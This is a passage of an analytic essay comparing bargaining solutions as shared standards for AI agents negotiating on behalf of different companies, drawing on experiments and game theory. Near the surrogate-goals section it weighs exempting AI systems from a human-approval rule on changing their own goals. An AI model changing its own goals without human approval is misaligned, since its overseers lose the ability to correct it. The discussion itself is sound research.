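The same restriction shows why independence of irrelevant alternatives is useful. The Nash solution is (8.4, 2.9) with or without the deals that give A more, so the agents don't need to agree on whether those deals are possible. Agents using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution must agree on what each side's best deal is, even though neither side expects to get its best deal.

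The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are often not very far apart. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) scales each side's payoffs from 0 to 1 and looks for the feasible set on which two solutions differ most. For Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, that set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). The Nash solution there is (0.5, 1), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (2/3, 2/3). In the running example, the two solutions are about half as far apart.

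The utilitarian solution can be almost twice as far from either of the other two. If the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1), it selects (1, 0.01), while the other two give each side about half. Steinerberger compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Here, an advantage of only 0.01 is enough for A to get almost everything. Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness, because the payoffs in this example are already on a scale from 0 to 1.

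### Options that agents cannot divide

The standard theory assumes that agents can draw lots between deals. Without lots, a symmetry requirement, meaning that symmetric problems must have equal payoffs, can rule out good deals. Peitler gives an example in which two agents can choose only between (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and no deal. The requirement would force them to choose no deal, although either of the others is far better for both. The obvious fix is to let the rule accept both deals and break the tie in some other way.

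Bargaining solutions differ in how well they work when options are indivisible. Suppose the best deals give the two sides payoffs of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and they may also choose anything worse than either. One extension of the Nash solution selects both deals. The corresponding extension of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (0.5, 0.5), even though either of the best deals would give one side twice as much without hurting the other. A standard for indivisible options would need to rule out such waste explicitly.

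Even people who allow lotteries can disagree about what they are for. When two agents want one indivisible item, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a coin toss and treat it as better than giving the item to either agent outright. Peitler considers this irrational, because if a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, it can't be better than all of them. The American Arbitration Association says the arbitrators it appoints for commercial disputes decide clearly for one party in more than 94.5% of cases, and Peitler takes this as a sign that fairness need not mean equal expected outcomes.

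The usual reply is that a fair chance matters even to the person who loses. Peitler answers that people may value a public coin toss for itself or use it to break a tie, and that a toss guards against a biased arbitrator, but that none of these reasons makes a secret toss better than a direct decision. They are good reasons for developers to draw lots, though, because the tosses would be public, ties would be common, and each company would suspect a rule that always favoured its rival.

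People readily invent such lotteries. In an experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, 112 people bargained in pairs over small sets of contracts and could chat for two minutes. When two unequal contracts mirrored each other, such as (120, 40) and (40, 120), many pairs chose between them by playing rock-paper-scissors over the chat. The game wasn't binding, but the losers almost always honoured the result. Pairs with only one unequal contract almost never did this, so lotteries may be less acceptable when the options are not mirror images.

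### More parties and the cost of computing

With three parties, equal shares can be wasteful. Suppose A and B both want the only free slot in a schedule, and C gets everything it wants whichever of them has it. A fair coin toss gives A and B half of their maximum each, on average, and C all of its own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would cut C to half as well, because it gives every party the same fraction of its maximum. The egalitarian solution would do the same if everyone's maximum is 1. Raising the smallest share as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, avoids this waste. The Nash solution gives A and B half each and C everything without this extra step. The utilitarian solution needs a tie-break, because the sum is the same whatever the odds of the toss.

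The two-party theory also does not cover partial deals within larger groups. If A and B can make a deal without C, the standard must specify whether C's refusal ends the whole negotiation or only C's part in it.

When agents can divide goods freely or draw lots, any of the four solutions is rarely difficult to calculate. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that programs for this kind of optimisation are mature, and describes earning people's trust in the proposed division as the harder task. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes slightly more work because the agents must first find each side's best deal.

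Bargaining solutions are harder to compute when the items are indivisible. Two agents can divide 30 items in more than a billion ways. If each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items, the utilitarian division is still easy to find, because each item goes to the agent that values it more. The other three solutions have no such shortcut, so agents may have to approximate them. Two agents using different approximation methods could make incompatible demands under the same rule, so the standard would have to specify the method too.

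The agents may also be unable to put numbers on their payoffs. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proposes a mediator that asks each agent only which direction it would like the current proposal to move in. This might suit agents whose principals can say which of two similar deals they prefer but not by how much.

### What should count as no deal

Suppose B in the running example has an outside offer worth 2.5. The table compares the four solutions with and without this offer. In the last column, each side's maximum is its best payoff among deals that both would accept, and the utilitarian solution chooses only among those deals.

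| Solution | No outside offer | B has an offer worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1, 4.1 | 2.05, 4.55 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 5.0, 3.9 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 5.1, 3.8 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 | 9.15, 2.5 |

Without that restriction, the utilitarian solution would still be (9.9, 2.1), and B would do better to walk away. With it, B gets exactly what it could get elsewhere, so it gains nothing from the deal. The other solutions give B more than its outside offer but considerably reduce A's payoff. Under the Nash solution, A loses 3.3 and B gains only 0.9. Deciding what counts as no deal can therefore affect A more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which differ by 1.6 for A when there is no outside offer.

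B can argue that it gives up 2.5 by accepting the deal, so only anything above 2.5 is a gain. A can reply that B's offer may reflect B's wealth or market position, which a fair rule needn't reward. A compromise is to treat an outside offer as a floor. The agents calculate the solution from (0, 0) and adjust it only if one side would get less than it could get elsewhere. B's offer of 2.5 would then change nothing under the egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky or Nash solution, since B already gets at least 2.9. The agents would also argue less about an offer's exact value, because most offers would have no effect.

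In commerce, the status quo is a natural baseline. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over tariffs, and if they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. When the parties can harm each other, the likely result of failed talks may be very different from the status quo. Developers who don't want to reward the power to do damage could specify a baseline in which each side keeps what it has and neither attacks.

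### Which rules people use and endorse

A standard will be easier to defend if its results resemble what people would accept. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested the axioms with 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The researchers varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person would get without a deal, and the tax on large earnings.

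Pairs agreed in 86% of cases, and 99% of these agreements used all the hens. When the two positions were identical, about 90% of pairs split the hens equally. The results also supported independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, but not scale invariance. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still have given each person 75 hens, but the usual agreement gave 50 to the person with the better layers and 100 to the other, so both earned the same.

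Some participants wanted an equal split enough to accept less than they would have earned without a deal. In one version, one person would have earned 180 units without a deal and at most 100 from an equal split, but equal splits were still the most common agreement. Just over half of all agreements in that version left one side worse off than no deal. Equal splits became rare only when they would have cost someone at least 62% of what they would have earned without a deal.

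Equal division was the most common agreement in all versions. The rule that came closest to the results on average was "deal-me-out", which divides the earnings equally unless one person's fallback is worth more than an equal share. In that case, that person gets just enough to match their fallback and the other gets the rest. A fallback only sets a minimum share under this rule, and the participants mostly seemed to treat it that way. An extra hen in someone's fallback usually raised their share by less than a tenth of a hen, while the Nash solution would have raised it by half a hen when there was no tax.

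These results don't show that people reject scale invariance in general, because the participants could see both sides' earnings and compare them in money. In Roth and Murnighan's earlier experiments, bargainers who didn't know the other side's prize tended to divide the lottery tickets equally. People may equalize earnings when they can compare them, and otherwise equally divide whatever they are bargaining over.

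People are also less likely to choose equality the more it reduces their combined earnings. Galeotti and colleagues offered pairs an equal contract alongside two unequal ones, (120, 40) and (40, 120). When the equal contract was worth 80 each, 95% of pairs chose it. At 60 each, 79% did, and at 50 each, 46%. If people care only about their own earnings, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts the equal contract in all three cases, while the Nash solution predicts it only at 80. The pairs' behaviour fell between these predictions. Few pairs chose the equal contract when it paid 30 or 40 each, so that one side could gain without the other losing.

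Choices in this experiment also violated independence of irrelevant alternatives. When the choice was between (50, 50) and (40, 120), 32% of pairs chose the equal contract. Adding (120, 40) raised this to 46%, apparently because (50, 50) now looked like a compromise. Navarro and Veszteg's results were more favourable to the axiom, but they used taxes to remove extreme divisions, and this may be less noticeable than removing one of three contracts.

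People with no stake in the outcome judge differently. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked Americans to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. In one example, the first proposal saved every group $51, while the second saved one group $1 and the other two $101 each. The second has the larger total, $203 against $153, but the first has a much larger product.

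When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers to questions without charts matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%, even when the chart showed only totals. The participants also preferred the product to the rule that maximises the smallest benefit. However, the main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. A proposal that gave one group almost nothing had a very low product, so many answers may reflect a dislike of leaving a group out and be weak evidence for the exact formula.

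Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the product too, but later models don't show a stable preference for any one rule. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models from 2024 rarely produced the most equal division when they had to work out a division themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked it when they could choose from a menu.

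In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the role of one of four people sharing ten items and compared their judgments with those of 150 humans. The models were stricter about what they called fair, and unlike the humans, they almost never accepted a swap that left them worse off and someone else better off. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the most common human answer 68% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 gave it 82% of the time. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to compare it with a threshold for fairness, but when asked whether to swap, they tended to consider their own payoff. A developer therefore can't choose a rule by asking models what is fair.

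### Conditions that favour each solution

In ordinary trade, where payoffs are profits and agents can pay each other, three of the solutions give the same result. Developers can write a standard under which agents find the most profitable deal and share the gain equally. They would still have to agree on how to treat outside offers, and laboratory evidence suggests customers would accept a floor.

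The egalitarian solution is easiest to defend when payoffs are in money but agents can't pay each other. It resembles what bargainers do when they can see each other's earnings, both sides can easily check it, and adding an option can't leave either of them worse off. It becomes hard to defend when equalizing payoffs greatly reduces the total. In the running example it produces a total of 8.2 out of a possible 12, and many of the pairs Galeotti and colleagues studied gave up equal earnings at a similar ratio.

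The utilitarian solution suits companies that bargain with each other often and whose agents are about equally likely to be in either position, if both companies follow the rule even when it goes against them. Peitler considers the unweighted sum of payoffs appropriate when payoffs have an absolute meaning, such as the amount people would pay for an outcome.

When the parties' payoffs can't be measured in a common unit, the main candidates are the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is better when two parties expect new options to keep appearing and can agree on each side's best deal. It is also easy to explain, since a company can tell a customer, for example, that each side got 68% of the most it could have had. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two payoffs, which most customers would find harder to understand.

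The Nash solution is better when there are many parties, when options are indivisible, or when agents may disagree about extreme deals that neither expects to get. It also has some support from theories of how self-interested agents bargain. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 model by Van Damme in which each side names a bargaining rule. If the two rules conflict, neither side may receive more than its own rule gave it, and both apply their rules again to the deals that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name the Nash solution. In Binmore and colleagues' experiment, groups that started near the Nash solution also stayed close to it.

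Serious conflicts between AI systems would probably lack a common unit for comparing the parties' gains, and could involve several parties and indivisible goods. These features favour the Nash solution. But the Nash solution is not monotonic, which would also matter in such conflicts, because a party that expects a new option to reduce its share has a reason to block it, even if the option would make a peaceful settlement better for everyone.

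## If developers cannot settle on one solution

Each developer can find a respectable argument for the solution that suits it, so talks about a single solution may well fail. Developers could then adopt a procedure that turns two rival solutions into one deal, or give each agent a list of solutions it may accept. They could also leave open how to divide the gains and agree only on what happens when a negotiation breaks down.

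### Combining two rival rules

Economists call the study of such procedures meta-bargaining. Each side names a bargaining solution, and the procedure uses the two solutions to work out a deal. The procedure mentioned earlier as support for the Nash solution comes from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* by van Damme (1986). Whenever the two sides' demands are incompatible, this procedure shrinks the feasible set, and both sides apply their solutions again to the smaller set.

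In the running example, suppose A names the Nash solution and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A demands 8.4 and B demands 3.4, but no deal gives them both what they demand. The procedure removes all deals that give A more than 8.4 or B more than 3.4. The Nash solution is still (8.4, 2.9), so A's demand stays the same. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each side's maximum, and the maxima are now 8.4 and 3.4. The point on the frontier where both sides get the same fraction of their maximum is about (7.70, 3.12), so B now demands 3.12. The demands are still incompatible, so the procedure cuts the set again.

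| Round | A's maximum | B's maximum | A demands | B demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8.4 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 3.40 | 8.4 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 3.12 | 8.4 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 3.00 | 8.4 | 2.95 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 2.95 | 8.4 | 2.92 |

B's distance from the Nash share of 2.9 roughly halves each round. It never reaches zero, so a working version would have to stop once it fell below an agreed margin.

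Van Damme's theorem covers rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a side is not made worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Among these rules, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem, though other choices can be equilibria in particular problems. Here, once A names the Nash solution, B ends up with 2.9 whether it names the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

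Nash's theorem helps explain the result. The procedure removes deals that neither rule chose, and the Nash solution is the only rule with the first three properties whose choice never changes when such deals are removed. A side that names it can therefore keep its demand unchanged while the other side's demand falls. In effect, the procedure builds in independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected.

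The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are not scale invariant, so the theorem does not cover them. If B names the egalitarian solution, B demands 4.1, and removing the deals above 4.1 does not change this demand. A keeps demanding 8.4 and B keeps demanding 4.1, so the procedure never ends. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) designed a version that accepts any bargaining solution and any number of players, and it also supports the Nash solution.

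The procedure can also waste value, since its result need not be Pareto optimal, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*. If A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names the Nash solution, their demands of 6.8 and 2.9 are compatible, and they get the same poor deal as in the demand game. Naeve-Steinweg proposed a modified procedure that leads to the same conclusion as van Damme's and has other desirable properties.

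### How the procedure affects which rule wins

The best rule for a developer to name depends on the procedure for resolving disagreements. Suppose the developers average the two deals that their rules select. Averaging the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals gives a seemingly fair (7.6, 3.15), but A could raise its payoff to 8.35 by naming the utilitarian solution, and B has a similar reason to name the egalitarian one. If both do so, they get (7.0, 3.1), although another deal would give B about 0.24 more without lowering A's payoff. Averaging is much better than a clash, but it encourages both developers to name extreme rules.

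Economists have found procedures that favour each of the main alternatives to the Nash solution. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a variant of a mechanism by Chun in which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. Naeve-Steinweg followed in 2002 with *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*.

Even a small change to a bargaining procedure can change which solution it produces. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, studied a four-stage negotiation. Both sides state a claim. Both then commit to a probability of ending the talks if the other side insists on its claim. The side with the lower probability proposes a compromise, and the other side either accepts it or insists on its own claim and risks ending the talks. The result is the Nash solution if neither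 side may revise its claim, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if the sides may revise their claims without limit.

In the running example, suppose A claims 8.4, which leaves 2.9 for B, and B claims 3.4, which leaves 6.8 for A. If claims are final, A would accept up to a 19% risk of breakdown rather than settle for 6.8, because an 81% chance of 8.4 is worth about 6.8. B would accept a risk of only about 15% rather than settle for 2.9, so B is in the weaker position. Neither side can improve on its Nash share by claiming more, because a larger claim weakens its position.

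If claims are only a starting point, neither side has a reason to moderate its claim, so A claims 10 and B claims 5. Each commits to a 32% chance of ending the talks if the other insists. Insisting is then worth 6.8 to A and 3.4 to B, the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, so they accept that deal.

Developers who understand these results will know which solution each procedure favours, and may argue about the procedure instead. This is a form of the regress that Torges described. A procedure helps only if developers find it easier to agree on how to negotiate than on how to divide the gains. This is possible because procedural rules, such as whether a company may revise its first offer, can look neutral. Even then, a procedure would replace only one line of the standard, and the agents' demands can still clash if they start from different feasible sets or disagreement points.

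### Agents that can switch rules

Developers could skip the procedure and build agents that accept more than one rule. Stastny and colleagues did this with their tit-for-tat agents, which had clashed badly when each followed a single welfare function. Each new agent has a list of welfare functions and starts by following one. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. If the other player is cheating, the agent punishes it as before. Checking for a difference in rules first keeps the agent from punishing a partner just for having a different idea of fairness.

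In the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no welfare function. Otherwise, their payoffs came close to the Pareto frontier. Results also improved significantly in the asymmetric Coin Game, even when only one of the two agents could switch.

An agent has little to lose by adding a rule to those it accepts if its partner follows only that rule, since the alternative is usually no deal. But the extra rule can leave the agent worse off if its partner is flexible. Stastny and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts either the utilitarian or the inequality-averse welfare function. If its partner accepts only the inequality-averse function, they always use that one.

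An agent can exploit a flexible partner without being completely stubborn. Suppose both agents in the running example accept the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and each draws one of the two every round until their draws match. The table shows what happens if the developers change how often their agents draw each solution.

| A's draws | B's draws | Average rounds to match | A gets on average | B gets on average |
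|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, 50% each | Either rule, 50% each | 2 | 7.60 | 3.15 |
| Nash 80% of the time | Either rule, 50% each | 2 | 8.08 | 3.00 |
| Nash 80% of the time | Kalai-Smorodinsky 80% of the time | 3.1 | 7.60 | 3.15 |
| Always Nash | Either rule, 50% each | 2 | 8.40 | 2.90 |
| Always Nash | Always Kalai-Smorodinsky | Never | 0 | 0 |

If only A's developer favours its preferred rule, A gets more and the agents agree just as quickly. If both developers do this, neither gets a better split and the agents take longer to agree. Each developer has a reason to favour its own rule more strongly than the other does, but if each agent insists on its own rule, they never reach a deal. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, because a more flexible agent reaches agreement more often but is easier to exploit.

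A list also lets a company choose whichever rule favors it in each deal. Suppose a company asks for the utilitarian split when its agent is in A's position and the egalitarian split when its agent is in B's. If its partner always agrees, the company gets 9.9 and 4.1, an average of 7.0, while the partner gets 2.1 and 4.1, an average of 3.1. Each would have averaged 6.0 if both had used the utilitarian solution throughout. A flexible agent therefore needs to know which rules its partner has used before, or its developer needs the other company to commit to using the same rule in both positions.

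Developers could avoid much of this problem by holding a public lottery before each deal to choose a rule from the list. If each of the four rules in the running example had an equal chance, A would get 7.3 on average and B about 3.1, compared with 3.97 and 1.75 when the agents choose their rules independently. So most of the benefit comes from using the same rule, which developers can do without deciding which rule is best. They would still have to agree on the list and on each rule's odds. A's developer would want better odds for the utilitarian solution, but a small change in the odds changes the average payoffs only slightly, which leaves room for compromise.

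The agents that Stastny and colleagues built could choose only from a short list the researchers had written, and they switched by a fixed procedure. The researchers suggest training agents to deliberate together about the principles behind different solutions, such as the axioms. This might help if both agents are open to persuasion, but it would not protect a persuadable agent from one whose developer had trained it never to be persuaded.

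### Making failure less costly

When bargaining can end in serious damage, developers may care more about limiting the damage than about the exact division. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries.

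Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil, and each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. By default, each country raises an army, because a country without one would be invaded. If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Neither government can predict what the delegates will do, and they have no agreed way to find out.

The governments can avoid war without agreeing on who should get the desert. Both tell their delegates not to raise an army, but to choose as if conflicting demands would still be as bad as war. The delegates now face a problem with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there will be no war because neither side has raised an army.

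| | Default payoffs | Payoffs the delegates act on | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In this game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Avoiding war raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need this calculation to see that the new instructions are worthwhile, because the instructions help if the delegates clash and change nothing otherwise.

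The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each government must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5.

The second assumption is more doubtful for AI agents. A language model that has information that a clash is harmless may not bargain as if the clash were a war, even if instructed to. Developers could test this by comparing how often an agent gives way in the two cases.

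A standards body could use the same reasoning to compare negotiation protocols. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends that reasoning to choices between games with several equilibria. Sometimes one game is better than another for everyone, even though nobody can predict which equilibrium the players will reach in either.

### Whether each side would accept the change

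Each side may be reluctant to adopt a change even if it would benefit everyone once all had adopted it. A developer might worry that its willingness to soften a conflict will encourage others to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each side would choose such a change for itself.

In this model, each side submits a computer program that can read the other side's program before acting. Being able to read the other program doesn't prevent a clash by itself. Suppose two assistants have to schedule a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and these values are reversed for the second. Both get 1 from slot 3, and nothing if the assistants choose different slots. If each side expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, both submit programs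 that always insist on their own favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a step called renegotiation. Each program keeps its original way of bargaining. If the two programs would clash and both allow renegotiation, they check whether their proposed improvements match. If so, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, the clash goes ahead. Here, both might propose slot 3.

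The two sides could also disagree about which improvement to make. Each program therefore announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs use an agreed method to choose an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee both sides at least their worst payoffs on the Pareto frontier. In the scheduling example, that minimum is 1 for each side. Neither side has to offer more, because a more generous offer could give the other side a reason to hold out for it.

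The size of the guarantee depends on the problem. In the running example, the frontier runs from (0, 5) to (10, 0), so each side's worst payoff on it is zero. That is no better than the disagreement point, so two companies whose agents fail to close an ordinary sale gain nothing from the guarantee. If a failed negotiation led to a war worth −5 to each side, the same guarantee would leave each side 5 better off. The method is therefore most useful in the severe conflicts that Torges worries about.

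Developers could raise the guarantee by first agreeing to rule out extreme deals. Suppose they accept only deals on the frontier between the egalitarian point (4.1, 4.1) and the utilitarian point (9.9, 2.1). The worst payoffs are then 4.1 for A and 2.1 for B, and the pair (4.1, 2.1) is feasible. Two companies that could not agree on any of the four rules might still accept this pair as their fallback, since each would get the same payoff as under the rule it likes least.

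The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must know all the payoffs, be able to read each other's programs exactly, and believe that the other side won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Companies are unlikely to show rivals the full workings of their agents, and reading a neural network's weights would not reveal its behaviour the way reading a short program does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange.

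### The risk of higher demands

If failure does less harm, each side has less reason to avoid it. The earlier example of firm and flexible agents shows how serious this can be. Suppose that two firm agents now get the fallback of (4.1, 2.1) instead of nothing when they meet, with A demanding its Nash share and B its Kalai-Smorodinsky share. The table compares the results once the proportion of firm agents on each side has settled at the point where being firm no longer does better than being flexible.

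| | No fallback | Fallback of (4.1, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A agents | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| Firm B agents | 10.5% | 22.9% |
| Negotiations in which both are firm | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| A's average payoff | 7.52 | 7.42 |
| B's average payoff | 3.13 | 3.09 |

With the fallback, a clash does less harm but happens more than six times as often, and both sides end up slightly worse off on average. The fallback would have helped both if the share of firm agents had stayed the same. It is therefore a safe improvement only if developers don't respond by making their agents more demanding.

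DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers two conditions that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its partner had not joined the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, because the agent must make the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that its partner would not join. For example, an agent might demand 60% from everyone, whether or not they have joined, because it expects most of them to join. If it would otherwise have demanded 50%, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

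The developers in the table violate the stricter condition, because they make more agents firm once they know about the fallback. It is an open question whether agents need to satisfy this condition before others will cooperate with them. Compliance would also be hard to check, since nobody can observe what a company would have demanded without the fallback.

The 2024 method for choosing an improvement offers the fallback to any partner that uses the same general type of program. Lukas Finnveden, who contributed to the agenda, pointed out that a partner therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the partner's behaviour appears to solve this problem, but the proof still needs checking.

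Another way to keep demands unchanged is to redirect threats. With a surrogate goal, a developer gives its agent a new goal that nobody else values, and the agent responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against its real interests. A threatener then has a reason to target the new goal, which is slightly easier to attack. If the threatener carries out the threat, the agent's principal loses nothing it originally cared about.

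Surrogate goals may work only if developers adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants AI companies to avoid ruling them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its system from changing its own goals without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a conflict left no human able to approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for that case would keep the option open, but it would weaken the safety rule, and the system might misjudge when the exception applied.

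### What remains to be divided

Safe Pareto improvements do not settle the original dispute. Aliceland and Bobbesia no longer fight over the desert, but they still don't know who will get it. Often they must also choose between several improvements that favour different sides, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side asks for, provided that no further safe improvement is possible, and still expect to gain by avoiding conflict.

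In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found ways to create more such improvements, partly by letting the players pay each other. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each loses 9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

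Suppose the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this by default, because swerving is always better. But conceding creates a larger total to share. The players can first play a symbolic version of Chicken by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and commit to actions and payments that depend on the result. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar commitments for the other results, every payoff moves halfway towards 5. The structure of the game stays the same, so the players should make the same choices, and neither can end up worse off.

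In the ordinary version of Chicken, without the option to concede, payments between the players are not enough, because the total payoff is already at its maximum of 6 unless they crash. The players could commit not to crash in reality even if both write "dare". This would save 24, but keeping the savings would give them less reason to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that they sell the right to the savings to an outsider in advance. In the game's mixed equilibrium, the chance of a crash is 1 in 36, so the right is worth about 0.67. If the outsider pays this much and the players share it, their combined average payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, and their incentives stay the same.

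This works like insurance in reverse, in that the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The outsider must not be able to influence the game, because it profits from a crash. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a crash look more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger, especially when combined with a symbolic game. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose between the improvements, because they let players shift gains from one side to the other.

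Choosing among the possible improvements is itself a bargaining problem. The feasible set contains those improvements, and the disagreement point is playing the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld used the Nash solution to measure how much each side would gain. Developers who had given up on a shared rule for dividing the original gains might therefore need one for dividing the gains from an improvement, although failing to agree would only leave them playing the original game.

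## What would hold developers to the agreement

Even after developers agree on one bargaining solution, each can retrain its agents to ask for more. Torges expects little of this, because an agreement to build compatible agents largely enforces itself. In a coordination game, a side that abandons the agreed outcome hurts itself as well as its partner, so the two sides need less monitoring than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by cheating a partner that cooperates. Clifton likewise describes an equilibrium between developers as a self-enforcing contract. A developer that departs from the standard causes clashes in which its own users also lose deals.

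### How often the other side must give way

Suppose the standard is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives A 6.8 and B 3.4 in the running example. If A's developer has A demand the Nash share of 8.4 instead, A gets 8.4 if B gives way and nothing if B insists on 3.4. A does better on average only if B gives way more than 81% of the time (6.8/8.4). If the standard is the Nash solution and B demands 3.4 instead of 2.9, B does better on average only if A gives way more than 85% of the time.

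These figures are encouraging because not every agent has to be strict. If just one in five B agents refuses to go below 3.4, A loses by asking for 8.4.

Higher stakes strengthen the deterrent. If each side loses 50 when negotiation fails, as might happen in a serious conflict, A gains by demanding 8.4 only if B gives way more than 97% of the time. But B also has much more to lose by refusing, so it may well give way more often.

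Some rules are easier to uphold than others. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society can sustain with the least enforcement. In one example, two people are making something worth $1, and either could steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. If they have agreed to split the dollar equally, a penalty of 10 cents is enough to prevent theft. If they have agreed on 70 and 30 cents, the penalty must be 30 cents, because the person with the smaller share has more to gain by stealing.

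The answer changes if the penalty is a risk of losing the deal. Tatur proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the easiest to sustain if all excessive demands, large or small, carry the same risk. The Nash solution is the easiest if small excesses carry little risk and larger ones carry more.

The next table applies both cases to the running example, assuming that agents demand only the shares at the corners of the frontier. In the last column, each move to the next corner counts as one step, and the risk rises in proportion to the number of steps.

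| Agreed solution | Risk needed if all excessive demands are equally risky | Risk needed per step if larger demands are riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 59% | 40% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 32% | 19% |
| Nash | 42% | 15% |
| Utilitarian | 58% | 28% |

An agent that rejects any demand above the agreed share creates the first kind of risk, while a human who approves deals and overlooks small excesses creates something closer to the second. In both cases, the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions need more enforcement here, because each leaves one side with less than half of its maximum.

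The easiest division to enforce isn't necessarily fair. If one of the two people in Tatur's example has to spend 5 cents to steal the unfinished product, the easiest division to enforce gives that person 47.5 cents and the other 52.5. By the same logic, a developer whose agents are harder to restrain could ask for a larger share.

### When departing from the standard pays

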